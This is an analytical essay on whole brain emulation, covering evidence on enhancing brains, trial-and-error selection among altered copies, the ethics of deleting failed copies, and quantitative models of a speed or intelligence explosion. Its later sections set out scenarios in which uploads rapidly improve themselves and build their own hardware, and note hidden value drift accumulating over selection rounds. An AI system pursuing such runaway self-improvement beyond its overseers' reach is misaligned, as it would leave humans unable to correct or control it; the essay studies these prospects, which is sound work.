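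Hanson's position is compatible with his 1994 argument that uploading should work because brains tolerate small disturbances. That argument may seem to imply that brains should also tolerate modification, but a brain may cope well with slight errors scattered over billions of cells and still do badly when someone alters how its regions work together. Even if a brain survives a change, it may not work any better.

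### What biology suggests about room for improvement

People have long tried to improve biological brains, mostly without understanding them. Their results are some evidence of what an operator could achieve with equally limited knowledge.

Brain size is an obvious thing to change, since an operator could add simulated neurons without having to fit them inside a skull. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3.6 IQ points higher. This suggests that size is a small part of what separates a clever person from an average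 one. The studies don't show whether adding neurons would make anyone cleverer, because they compare people who grew up with different brains and may differ in other ways too.

Schooling has a larger effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, analysed 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. The average gain from an extra year of school was about one IQ point in studies that adjusted for an earlier intelligence test, and about five in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Studies of reforms that kept pupils at school for longer fell in between. So a brain can do better on intelligence tests without any change to its basic design. But the gains may come from particular skills rather than general ability, and nobody knows how long they would keep adding up. An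 upload of a highly educated person, such as a professor, would already have had most of this benefit.

Stimulant drugs are a crude way to change brain chemistry, but some slightly improve healthy adults' thinking. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by about twice that on tests of recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no significant effect. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would be about three IQ points, though most of these trials tested narrower skills than an IQ test does.

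Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different occasions. Each time, participants chose which items to pack into a knapsack with a weight limit to maximise total value. On the drugs they spent more time and tried more combinations, but chose worse ones. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. This matters for uploads because operators would probably choose very able people, who may have the least to gain.

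The evidence on electrical stimulation is mixed. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) reviewed single sessions of weak direct current through the scalp in healthy people and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses, though other researchers disputed their methods. Results are better for alternating current, which can push brain rhythms into step. *A meta-analysis suggests that tACS improves cognition in healthy, aging, and psychiatric populations*, by Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023), covers 102 studies and reports modest to moderate gains in memory, attention and reasoning. The gains were larger when researchers had modelled where the current would flow. When researchers stimulated two regions at once, performance could improve or decline depending on the relative timing of the currents. This suggests that part of the problem is poor aim, which the operator of an emulated brain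 would not have.

Removing half the brain is the most drastic of these interventions. Surgeons do it to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) compared IQ scores for 53 patients and found changes of less than 15 points in 34 of them. Granovetter et al. (2022) tested patients on recognising words and faces, which normally depend on opposite halves of the brain. Patients averaged above 80 percent correct whichever half remained, but did significantly worse than people with whole brains.

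These patients are strong evidence against the idea that the brain is too fragile to alter, but they don't show that brains are easy to improve. The half that surgeons removed was diseased, so the healthy half had often started taking over its work years earlier, and many of the children had low scores before the operation. Recovery also depends on the brain's ability to rewire itself, which is strongest in childhood. An adult upload may have little of this ability, and an upload whose synapses cannot change would have none.

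### What an operator can do that a neurosurgeon cannot

The operator of an emulated brain could record from every neuron, whereas a neurosurgeon can record from only a tiny fraction of a patient's neurons and has to damage some tissue to reach others. Hanson's 1994 figure of 10¹⁵ bits for the state of a brain implies that one complete snapshot would take up 125 terabytes. He now thinks uploads could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes, which comes to about 36 petabytes per subjective day. Jonas and Kording's experiment with the chip suggests that recordings alone would not explain how the brain works. But an operator with a theory of how memory works could check it against every cell involved.

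The operator could also alter one type of receptor in one region, whereas a pill reaches the whole brain and the rest of the body. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that this precision would make the equivalents of psychiatric drugs much stronger and more versatile. A stimulant, for example, could act only on the regions that control attention, without affecting the heart. Alexander compares the operator to someone who doesn't know how to write a web page but can work out how to change its background colour.

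Alexander is probably too quick to set side effects aside. Hanson warned in 1994 that failed uploads might go mad because their makers had badly modelled the hormones that regulate emotion. An upload therefore needs at least some simulated body chemistry, and a change to the brain could disrupt it. The participants who worked on the knapsack problem also made poor choices because the drugs affected their thinking, and more precise targeting might or might not fix that.

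The operator's third advantage is being able to undo a change completely. Hanson expects employers to replace a depressed or lovesick upload with a version saved before the trouble began, instead of trying to cure it. The same method would work after a failed enhancement if someone noticed the failure, but a loss of judgement might take years to show. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience a year in about nine hours, so it could complete a long trial quickly. On hardware that can barely run one upload at normal speed, the trial would still take years.

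Copies would make such trials far more sensitive as well. A trial with separate drug and placebo groups needs about 2,200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as modafinil's, mostly because people differ so much to begin with. If those differences account for 90 percent of the variation in scores, the same trial on copies of one person needs about 220 copies. The result would hold for that person's brain, but the operator would have to repeat the trial on copies of other people to learn whether it was general.

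Testing changes on copies of a mind raises an ethical problem that human trials don't. In August 1999 another futurist, who posted as den Otter, proposed testing new settings on slow copies of himself, then ending each copy or merging with it. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed.

### Candidate modifications

Adding modules to a brain has precedents in nature and medicine. Hanson observed in 1994 that evolution improved the brain largely by leaving old systems alone and wrapping new ones around them. The cochlear implant sends sound to the auditory nerve through about 20 electrodes, although the nerve has some 30,000 fibres. Its designers didn't have to decode what the brain does with the signal. Patients who lost their hearing as adults usually learn to understand speech through the implant over several months, because their brains adapt to it.

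This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's plan, since a new module could work even if its makers understood only roughly what to send. But the implant restores a sense the brain had already learned to use. People born deaf who receive one only as adults generally benefit much less. A module for understanding neurons would be entirely new to the brain, and an adult upload might never learn to use it well.

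Copies of the same upload might be easier to connect to each other than different uploads would be. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that uploads could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Two recent copies would match neuron for neuron, so nobody would have to work out which areas correspond. This would let the two minds communicate more closely, but it wouldn't necessarily make either of them think better.

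Replacing a module may require even less understanding. An operator could record everything that enters and leaves a region, then train a simpler program until it produced the same outputs. Yudkowsky guessed that simulating neurons in full detail would take about a thousand times as much computing power as the thinking requires, so the replacement could use far less. The main gain would be speed, since training a program to imitate a region would not push it to outperform that region. The program might also be just as hard to understand as the neurons it replaced.

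Anyone enlarging a brain region would have to work out how to wire in the new neurons. One approach would be to duplicate each neuron and halve the strength of the outgoing connections from both copies. The enlarged region would at first behave much as before, and learning could then lead the duplicates to specialise. Nobody has tried this on an emulated brain, and it would depend entirely on the emulation's ability to learn. Yudkowsky's version would give more power to modules that search through possibilities, but nobody has located such modules.

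Changing the brain's chemistry would take the least new knowledge, and it has worked in animals. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra copies of the gene for one part of a receptor involved in forming memories. The mice learned and remembered better on several tests. Two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues found that mice with the same change also responded more strongly to lasting pain. An operator might avoid this by changing the receptor only in brain regions involved in memory. Brains also often compensate for changes in their chemistry, which is one reason people develop tolerance to drugs. A faithful emulation would compensate too, unless the operator disabled the mechanism responsible.

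Many small changes might still add up to a large one. Hanson expects competition to push wages close to the cost of hardware by the time uploads have about 1,000 useful modifications to choose from. If just 20 of them improved general ability by 0.2 standard deviations each, and the gains added up, the total would be four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points. A gain that large in people who were already exceptional would take uploads well beyond the human range, which Hanson expects them to stay near.

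The gains probably wouldn't simply add up. Several of the modifications might improve attention in the same way, so the later ones would add less. Others would have drawbacks, as the change to the mice did. Many wouldn't improve intelligence at all. One of Hanson's examples suppresses sexual desire so that uploads waste less time, and Alexander worries most about modifications that would make workers unable to let their minds wander. These changes would be useful to an employer but wouldn't make an upload better at understanding its own brain.

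## Could trial and error replace understanding?

An operator who can't predict which changes would improve an emulated brain could try thousands of them and keep the ones that work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the fullest account of this method. The operator starts with one working upload and makes thousands or millions of copies. Each copy receives a different alteration, such as the software equivalent of a drug, a genetic change or an operation, and all of them take the same tests. The operator then uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest to free the hardware. Shulman expected most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but he thought some might make it more productive.

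Programmers call this kind of search an evolutionary algorithm. In online discussions of uploading, some people have argued that such a search could start an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. At first, every improvement would come from trial and error. Eventually the altered upload would be clever enough to understand its own brain and improve itself deliberately, ideally before the search had changed its values much.

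### How a brain responds to random changes

Hanson doubts that the search would get far. According to one participant in those discussions, he thinks brains are fragile and nobody knows enough to pick out the helpful changes, so nearly all changes would do harm. The participant replied that people can function with half a brain, and that electrical stimulation already improves some narrow abilities. The participant also reported a conversation in which Hanson did not seem very confident that nobody would use the method to make uploads much more intelligent, though he doubted that this would dramatically change their society. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what Hanson thinks.

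Brains tolerate damage, so many altered copies would still work well enough to take a test, but trial and error also needs some changes that make a copy better.

Some parts of the brain are probably much more sensitive to changes than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) contrasts neurons' moment-to-moment responses with learning rules, which govern how synapses change over hours and days. The responses seem robust, but the learning rules seem delicate. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for a long time, with altered emotions and personality. Changing the learning rules is therefore a promising way to look for improvements, but damage could take months of subjective time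 to appear.

An operator could copy genetic differences found among healthy people instead of making random changes. These differences have at least proved compatible with a normal life, so copying them should do less harm on average, although it limits the search to variations that have already arisen naturally.

### What the best of many copies would gain

If the altered copies' abilities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of 10 copies will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical copy. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 better, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. So a thousandfold increase in computing, from 10 copies to 10,000, multiplies the best copy's lead by only about 2.5.

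The operator can't observe ability directly and has to rely on a test. The average alteration also does some harm. With both included, the expected gain over the original upload is

gain = r × e × σ − m

Here *e* is the expected lead of the best of *n* copies, in standard deviations, and *σ* is the standard deviation of true ability among the altered copies. The correlation between test scores and true ability is *r*, and *m* is the amount by which the average alteration lowers ability. A round produces an improvement only if r × e is greater than m/σ.

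Nobody knows these values for an emulated brain. For illustration, let σ be three IQ points, roughly the effect of the most successful stimulant in healthy adults. The last column also assumes that the average alteration lowers IQ by three points.

| Copies tested | Perfect test, no average harm | r = 0.5, no average harm | r = 0.5, average harm of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +4.6 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
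| 100 | +7.5 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| 1,000 | +9.7 | +4.9 | +1.9 |
| 10,000 | +11.6 | +5.8 | +2.8 |

So a large enough search can succeed even when most changes are harmful. But if the average harm is six points instead of three, the operator needs nearly 20,000 copies to break even.

A noisy test also makes the winner look far better than it is, because the copy with the highest score has usually been lucky. In the example with 1,000 copies and an average harm of three points, the winner would appear about 16 points better than the original upload, but its real advantage would be less than two points.

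Better testing therefore helps more than extra copies. If each of the 1,000 copies takes nine independent tests instead of one, r rises from 0.5 to about 0.87 and the expected gain rises from 1.9 points to 5.4. Testing ten times as many copies once each would raise the gain only to 2.8. But repeating tests only reduces the effect of luck. If the tests measure something other than good thinking, such as speed on short puzzles, the operator will select for that however often the copies take them.

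The operator can also make the alterations smaller. If ability changes smoothly with the brain's settings, halving the size of a change halves the spread in ability but cuts the average harm to a quarter. Suppose the average alteration lowers ability by 12 points. The best of 1,000 copies, each tested nine times, would be about 3.6 points worse than the original. With alterations half the size, the best copy would be about 0.2 points better. So even if Hanson is right that nearly all changes do harm, the search might find improvements, but they could be too small to justify the search.

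These figures are probably optimistic because they assume a bell curve. A complicated mechanism has many more ways to get worse than to get better, so the real distribution is likely to have a long tail of badly damaged copies and a short tail of improved copies. In that case, the best of 10,000 copies might be only slightly better than the best of 100.

### When gains add up over many rounds

In the example, one round with 10,000 copies yields 2.8 points. Splitting those copies into ten successive rounds of 1,000 would yield almost 19 points if every round went as well as the first. The case for an intelligence explosion depends on accumulating gains over rounds like this, because no plausible number of copies would produce a very large gain in a single round.

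Twenty independent improvements of three IQ points each would add 60 points. Gaining that much by trial and error would take about 32 rounds at 1.9 points each, or about 11 at 5.4. Each new change would have to work with all the earlier ones, which is doubtful if brains resemble Hanson's tangled software. Later rounds would also have to keep finding helpful changes. If each round yielded half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain.

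Trial and error also depends on tests that keep working as the copies improve. Once the copies are better than any human, no human examiner can judge their reasoning in the ordinary way. Mathematical proofs and computer programs would still make good tests, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Political judgement and scientific taste would be harder to score.

Hidden damage could also accumulate. If each round had a 5 percent chance of adding a serious defect that the tests missed, such as value drift, an upload would have about an 80 percent chance of carrying at least one after 32 rounds. Longer tests would catch more defects, so an operator would have reason to be patient even when computing is cheap.

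An operator's tests might also select against self-enhancement. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a company develops an emulation called Emma by trial and error. Whenever Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, its engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They improve her memory and processing speed, but stunt her general capacity for self-improvement and make her averse to copying herself. This method would work equally well for any trait an operator could test, so it could produce an upload that was better at its job but less able to direct its own development.

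### What the tests would cost

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 altered copies for one subjective year each, at a speed-up of 1,000. The round would take about nine hours and require enough computing capacity to run a million brains at normal speed. If each round could start as soon as the previous one ended, the 11 to 32 rounds in the example would take four to twelve days.

Computing capacity makes trials possible, and trials can substitute for some of the missing knowledge of how brains work. This is the clearest way faster and cheaper computers could make modification feasible.

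The computing capacity required is enormous by present standards. If one brain needs 10¹⁸ calculations per second, the hardware to run a million brains would have cost about $345 trillion at 2024 prices. If hardware prices halved every two years, that total would fall to about $1.3 billion in 2060. If one brain needs only 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the hardware for a million would have cost about $345 billion in 2024.

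*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* provides a separate check by estimating the cost of running an emulation that can learn. Its central estimate is that each emulation would need 20,000 high-end graphics chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. By its estimates, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and current connections between chips would limit them to about five times human speed. At that speed, testing 1,000 copies for a subjective year would take about ten weeks, use half of those chips and cost $70 billion. Eleven rounds would take just over two years and cost about $770 billion, and thirty-two would take more than six years and cost $2.2 trillion.

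An operator could save most of this money by testing in stages. All 1,000 copies might run for one subjective day, the best 100 for another month, and the best 10 for another year. This uses about 21 subjective years of computing instead of 1,000, and takes only slightly longer from start to finish. But a day may be too short to reveal anything about learning or judgement, so the first stage might discard the best copies.

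Rounds of trial and error have to happen one after another, so running more copies can't make up for running them slowly. With enough hardware an operator could test a million copies at once, but a test that lasts a subjective year still takes a calendar year at normal speed. Other uploads running at the same speed as the test copies would also experience each round as a year, so they would have decades of subjective time to notice what was happening and respond, even if biological humans had only days.

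Operators may first look for ways to run an emulation with less computing. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman quotes Hanson's prediction that the developers of uploads would try "multitudes of ways to cut corners" and check each time that the upload stayed sane. Hanson expected this to make emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient before further gains became hard to find. This search is easier than a search for greater intelligence, because a modified copy only has to be no worse than the original. If it reduced the computing needed for one brain by a factor of 100, operators could then run 100 times as many tests on the same hardware.

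Bradley and Saad's story suggests how much more computation the search could take without a working mind to start from. Their company averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and the result, Emma, is at first too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. It takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to bring her to a state resembling a dream or psychosis, and about another million to make her coherent. The company then works on her goals and productivity for about ten million subjective years, which pass in just under two calendar years. That much testing would require the capacity of more than five million brains at normal speed, and would be enough for 10,000 rounds of 1,000 copies, with each round lasting a subjective year. Bradley and Saad chose these figures to make a moral point. An operator who copied one healthy person could skip the early stages.

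### Selecting without altering anyone

Operators can get some of the same benefits by selecting among unaltered people. The formula gives a much larger expected gain for this method, because m is zero when nobody is harmed and the spread in IQ among ordinary people is 15 points rather than three. If an operator scanned the best of 10,000 people according to a test with a correlation of 0.8, the expected result would be about 46 points above average. In the example with an average harm of three points and r of 0.5, the best of 10,000 altered copies gained 2.8 points. The candidates' careers would also provide decades of test results without using any computing.

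But choosing the ablest available person to scan works only once. The copies all start out identical, so further gains have to come from differences in what happens to them after scanning.

Training is the obvious source of such differences. Shulman proposes teaching thousands or millions of copies of the same upload by different methods and building the next generation from whichever learned best. He expects some methods to work only for that mind and others to help unrelated uploads too. Since training works through the brain's own ways of learning, it should produce far fewer broken minds than editing the brain directly.

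An operator can even select among moments in the life of a single upload. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. Shulman suggests saving an upload's state regularly, finding the moment when it was most productive, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In Hanson's scenario, most uploads are temporary copies like these, which end when a short task is done. Most have a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak productivity.

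Hanson agrees that many workers would be copies of one intensely trained upload, but in *Shulman On Superorgs* he points out that copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. An operator who keeps only the best all-rounder may end up with a mind that is worse at each job than the specialist it replaced. An operator who alters the brain, however, has an exact record of each change and can try two successful ones together in a single copy.

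Choosing and training people could fill the economy with minds as good as the most able humans at their best. In Vinge's terms, that is still weak superhumanity. Selection and training would probably come first because they are cheaper and safer, and they would give operators very capable staff for the harder search.

### The copies that fail

A search of 32 rounds with 1,000 copies each would create 32,000 minds and run them for a total of 32,000 subjective years. If Shulman is right that most alterations impair the copy or make it mentally ill, more than half of those minds would live that way for up to a year before the operator ended them.

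If uploads are conscious, this is a serious objection. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he thinks it best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Applied to people, the principle would give test copies the same protection as volunteers in medical trials, and no ethics committee would approve a trial that researchers expected to make most of its participants mentally ill.

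Bradley and Saad identify several wrongs in Emma's treatment, three of which apply directly to a search for better brains. The company creates her knowing that it will harm her for purposes that are mostly not her own. It makes her suffer. It also destroys many versions of her, including early ones too confused to threaten anybody, so it can't claim self-defence. The company might answer that those versions were better off dead, but that would mean admitting how badly it had treated them.

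An operator's best reply is prior consent. Emma was assembled from thousands of people, but an ordinary test copy begins as one person, who can agree to the experiment before being copied. Hanson argues that uploads could settle the terms of a copy's life beforehand, including when it will end. Some might not regard deletion as death if other copies carried on. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a person whose body is destroyed and exactly copied elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.

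Consent seems adequate for a copy that does an hour's work and stops, but much less so for a copy with an altered brain. The person who agreed was healthy and had never experienced the result, and the altered copy may no longer share that person's wishes. A badly impaired copy may also be unable to ask to withdraw, which a volunteer in a medical trial can do.

Operators could reduce the harm considerably. Trying alterations on emulated animals first would identify some of the changes that cause seizures or distress, although tests on mice can't reveal much about human reasoning. Testing in stages would also help, since 900 of every 1,000 copies would run for only a day. Operators could also pause copies instead of deleting them. A paused copy uses no processors, and storing its three to five petabytes at roughly $20 a terabyte would cost about as much as running it for two hours. Someone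 might later repair the copy, or at least ask it what it wanted.

Operators might not take this trouble. In Bradley and Saad's story, employees who worry about Emma tend to leave the company, and because she is so useful, most of the public ignores or rejects the idea that she is conscious. They compare this to how people have treated animals. They also found a passing remark in a simulation study of Parkinson's disease that there are no limits on what researchers may do to a virtual brain. That is reasonable to say of a model that nobody thinks is conscious, but researchers could keep the same attitude after that reason no longer applies.

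Uploads who experimented on copies of themselves might not be any more careful than other experimenters. Someone horrified by creating thousands of damaged versions of himself would never begin, so the people who did begin would be unusually willing to accept the damage. An operator who cares only about results has a financial reason to stop an obviously broken copy early, because it wastes expensive computing time, but has no such reason to stop a miserable copy that works well.

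## Would each improvement speed up the next?

Uploads that become better at research can use that skill to look for the next improvement. If each improvement then takes less time than the last, even a small early success could lead to enormous change within a few years. But if the remaining problems get harder faster than the uploads get better, progress slows down, even if the first results were impressive.

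### A day at a million times human speed

One of the fastest scenarios anyone has proposed involves no change to anybody's mind. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, called it the nanotech-uploading argument. He wanted to show that explosive progress was possible even if nobody worked out how to program a mind cleverer than a human one. It goes like this:

1. In the first half of the 21st century, engineers build a general assembler, a machine that can put together almost any object molecule by molecule.
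2. This technology lets them upload human brains.
3. It also lets them build computers with a million times the processing power of a brain. Bostrom cites Drexler's design for a mechanical one the size of a sugar cube.
4. The best human brains run on these computers at a million times normal speed, so one day gives each of them more than 2,000 subjective years.
5. In that time they almost certainly design better computers.
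6. They control a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speed, so they don't have to wait for humans to test their designs.
7. With enough raw materials, they build larger and faster computers to run on, and machines to fetch more materials.

Bostrom thought all of this could happen in less than 24 hours. The uploads are only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, because they think like the people they were copied from.

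The speed-up in the fourth step, like the speed of Hanson's seven-millimetre upload, depends on how much calculation a brain needs. If the million-fold figure assumes 10¹⁵ calculations per second but a brain actually needs 10¹⁸, an upload would experience less than three years in a day.

The laboratory matters even more. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) says that some companies can make short custom proteins to order within 72 hours. An upload running at a million times human speed would wait more than 8,000 subjective years for them. The 24-hour timetable therefore requires a working assembler and a very fast laboratory on the first morning. Without them, the uploads would have 2,000 subjective years to think but almost no way to find out whether they are right, whereas with them they could test thousands of designs before noon.

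### Objections to the timetable

Hanson and the philosopher Max More raised the main objections the same year, in comments on Vinge's essay rather than on Bostrom's message.

More pointed out that a very fast human mind would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower minds. It would also be no more imaginative than an ordinary person, and no better at following long chains of reasoning. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions of them working together would bring impressively quick improvements but no sudden break. He noted that cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, haven't yet made anyone much cleverer. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

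More wrote that physical change would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first. Bostrom's first step assumes that nanotechnology does come first, so the two disagree less about fast minds than about what tools those minds would have.

Hanson expected an early spurt of growth, as people made the easiest modifications to uploads and copied workers quickly. But he thought later improvements would be harder, because researchers start with the easy ones. Students learn the most valuable ideas first, and eventually each extra year of school adds less to their productivity. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate through the 20th century, and better computers made chip engineers more capable without making chips improve any faster.

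He also argued that a single increase in thinking speed lowers the cost of some kinds of work once, so output jumps but does not grow faster afterwards. This is right about a single speed-up, but Bostrom's uploads use their extra output to build faster computers for themselves, and then repeat the process.

Two years earlier, in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) had explained why he doubted that a small group could keep such a cycle going. If computing progress depended heavily on the number of researchers, he wrote, companies would hire many more of them, and if it depended heavily on their IQ, companies would pay much more for high IQs. He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the expense lay in the tedious work of trying them out. How much of that work got done depended on the size of the world market for computers. He argued that progress comes from many small improvements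 across the whole economy, so uploads would make the economy grow faster but would not cause a sudden burst of accelerating growth.

Hanson later gave an example in a 2008 debate, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up a team to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Its members understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, but their tools didn't make them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

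Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, and this limits what the example can show about uploads. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips".

### A model of the feedback

A simple model can express most of these disagreements with two numbers. Let *A* be the uploads' ability, starting at 1. The first number, *λ*, measures how much ability adds to research. When A doubles, the amount of research that uploads do in a calendar year rises by a factor of 2^λ. The second number, *β*, measures how fast the problems harden. When A doubles, the next one percent improvement takes 2^β times as much research as before. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

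A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

and each doubling of ability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If ability means only speed, and nothing outside the uploads' minds slows them down, λ is 1, because a mind that thinks twice as fast does twice as much work in a year. If ability means the number of copies, λ is probably lower, because copies may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

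Suppose the first doubling of ability takes ten years. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the second takes about seven years, the third takes five, and the times shrink so quickly that all the doublings together take about 34 years. Most of the growth comes at the end. Ability has risen 68-fold after 30 years and nearly 900-fold after 33. The equation gives infinite ability about a year later, so something the model leaves out, such as the laws of physics, must stop the growth first.

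With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling of ability takes 1.4 times as long as the last, so the second takes 14 years and the fifth takes 40. Ability still rises about 26-fold in a century.

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. An explosion can happen even as research gets harder, if better uploads add enough research to compensate. Hanson criticised people who imagine an engineer making itself one percent smarter over and over, with each step as hard as the last, which in the model means a β of zero.

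### Measured returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated how quickly research gets harder by comparing the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period studied, while the number of researchers needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. That gives a β of roughly 0.2.

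The American economy as a whole looks very different. According to Bloom and colleagues, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep productivity growing at a constant rate. Productivity takes around 40 years to double, so β is about 3.

The table shows what these values would imply for uploads if the first doubling took ten years.

| Case | λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
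|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems never harden | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | all doublings within 20 years |
| Problems harden as in chip density | 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | all within about 23 years |
| First example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | all within about 34 years |
| Ability and difficulty keep pace | 1 | 1 | 1 | a doubling every ten years |
| Second example above | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | the fifth doubling takes 40 years |
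| Problems harden as in the whole economy | 1 | 3 | 4 | the third doubling takes 160 years |

So the evidence from growth economics is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on which field is most like improving an upload. The chip figure seems the better guide for uploads that only want to run faster, since they need faster chips. It isn't much use for predicting progress in modifying brains, because nobody has ever made a long series of such modifications and counted the researchers needed.

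The figure for the whole economy may also be too pessimistic for uploads. When productivity doubles today, a country can pay for more research but can't quickly produce more scientists. In an economy of uploads, the extra income would buy computers to run more workers, which could raise λ well above 1.

These results support Hanson's 1996 argument that clever people alone don't make an industry accelerate. Chip companies hired many more researchers, and the pace of progress stayed about the same. But the likely reason is that the problems got harder while the researchers' brains didn't get any better.

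### Uploads that design their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses an example about savings to explain how a repeated gain differs from a single one. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500, the bond raises his income only once. If he reinvests most of the interest, his savings grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thought Intel's engineers were like the man when he spends his interest. They used computers, but he guessed that machines from ten years in the future would shorten the 18-month doubling time of their chips by only about a month.

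He then imagined that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, were uploads running on the chips they made. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work takes nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half. The series adds up to three years. If someone gave these engineers chips from six doublings ahead, they would make progress 64 times as fast by the calendar. At that speed, even ten years of work without any improvement in chips would last only 57 calendar days.

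This is the same as the top row of the table, except that the first doubling takes 18 months instead of ten years. With the measured β for chips, the whole series takes about three and a half years instead of three, so hardening at that rate makes little difference.

Yudkowsky called the scenario in *Sustained Strong Recursion* "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show what strong feedback looks like. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. A former Intel employee raised a more specific problem in the comments. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, the company could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Chips had become hundreds of times more complex while design cycles stayed about the same length, because the engineers' computers had also improved. But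 developing new manufacturing processes takes a lot of physical experimentation, and he thought much of that would go no faster.

His account weakens Yudkowsky's example in two ways. The first is the need for physical experiments. The second is that Intel's engineers had tools that kept getting faster relative to their own thinking, and uploads would not. When chips double in speed, an uploaded engineer and the engineer's design software both run twice as fast, so a simulation that used to take a subjective day still does. If the next chip is twice as complex, the simulation takes longer. The uploads could buy more processors for their tools, but the former employee said that few people could write software that made good use of large numbers of them. So uploads would probably improve chips less per subjective year than the historical pace suggests.

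Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this kind of runaway a "speed explosion" and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which minds design better minds, and notes that either could happen without the other. In his example, a machine takes two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and ten percent more intelligent. If this continued indefinitely, it would produce infinitely many generations within four calendar years, though he says the laws of physics rule this out.

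Practical limits would matter much earlier. Reaching Bostrom's speed-up of a million takes 20 doublings, and on Chalmers's schedule the twentieth would take two minutes. No factory can design, build and install a new computer in two minutes. A speed explosion therefore either stalls long before that point or needs something like Bostrom's assembler.

### Work that cannot go faster

Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel processors can speed up a program, also applies to research. Suppose a project takes a year, and a tenth of it is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. If uploads think 1,000 times as fast, the other 329 days of work take eight hours, and the project takes a little under 37 days. However fast the uploads think, the project can never go more than ten times as fast as before.

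By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's timetable leaves very little room for steps that run at their old pace. At a million times human speed, a century of pure thought takes 53 minutes, but a century's worth of research fits into one day only if such steps make up no more than about 0.003 percent of it.

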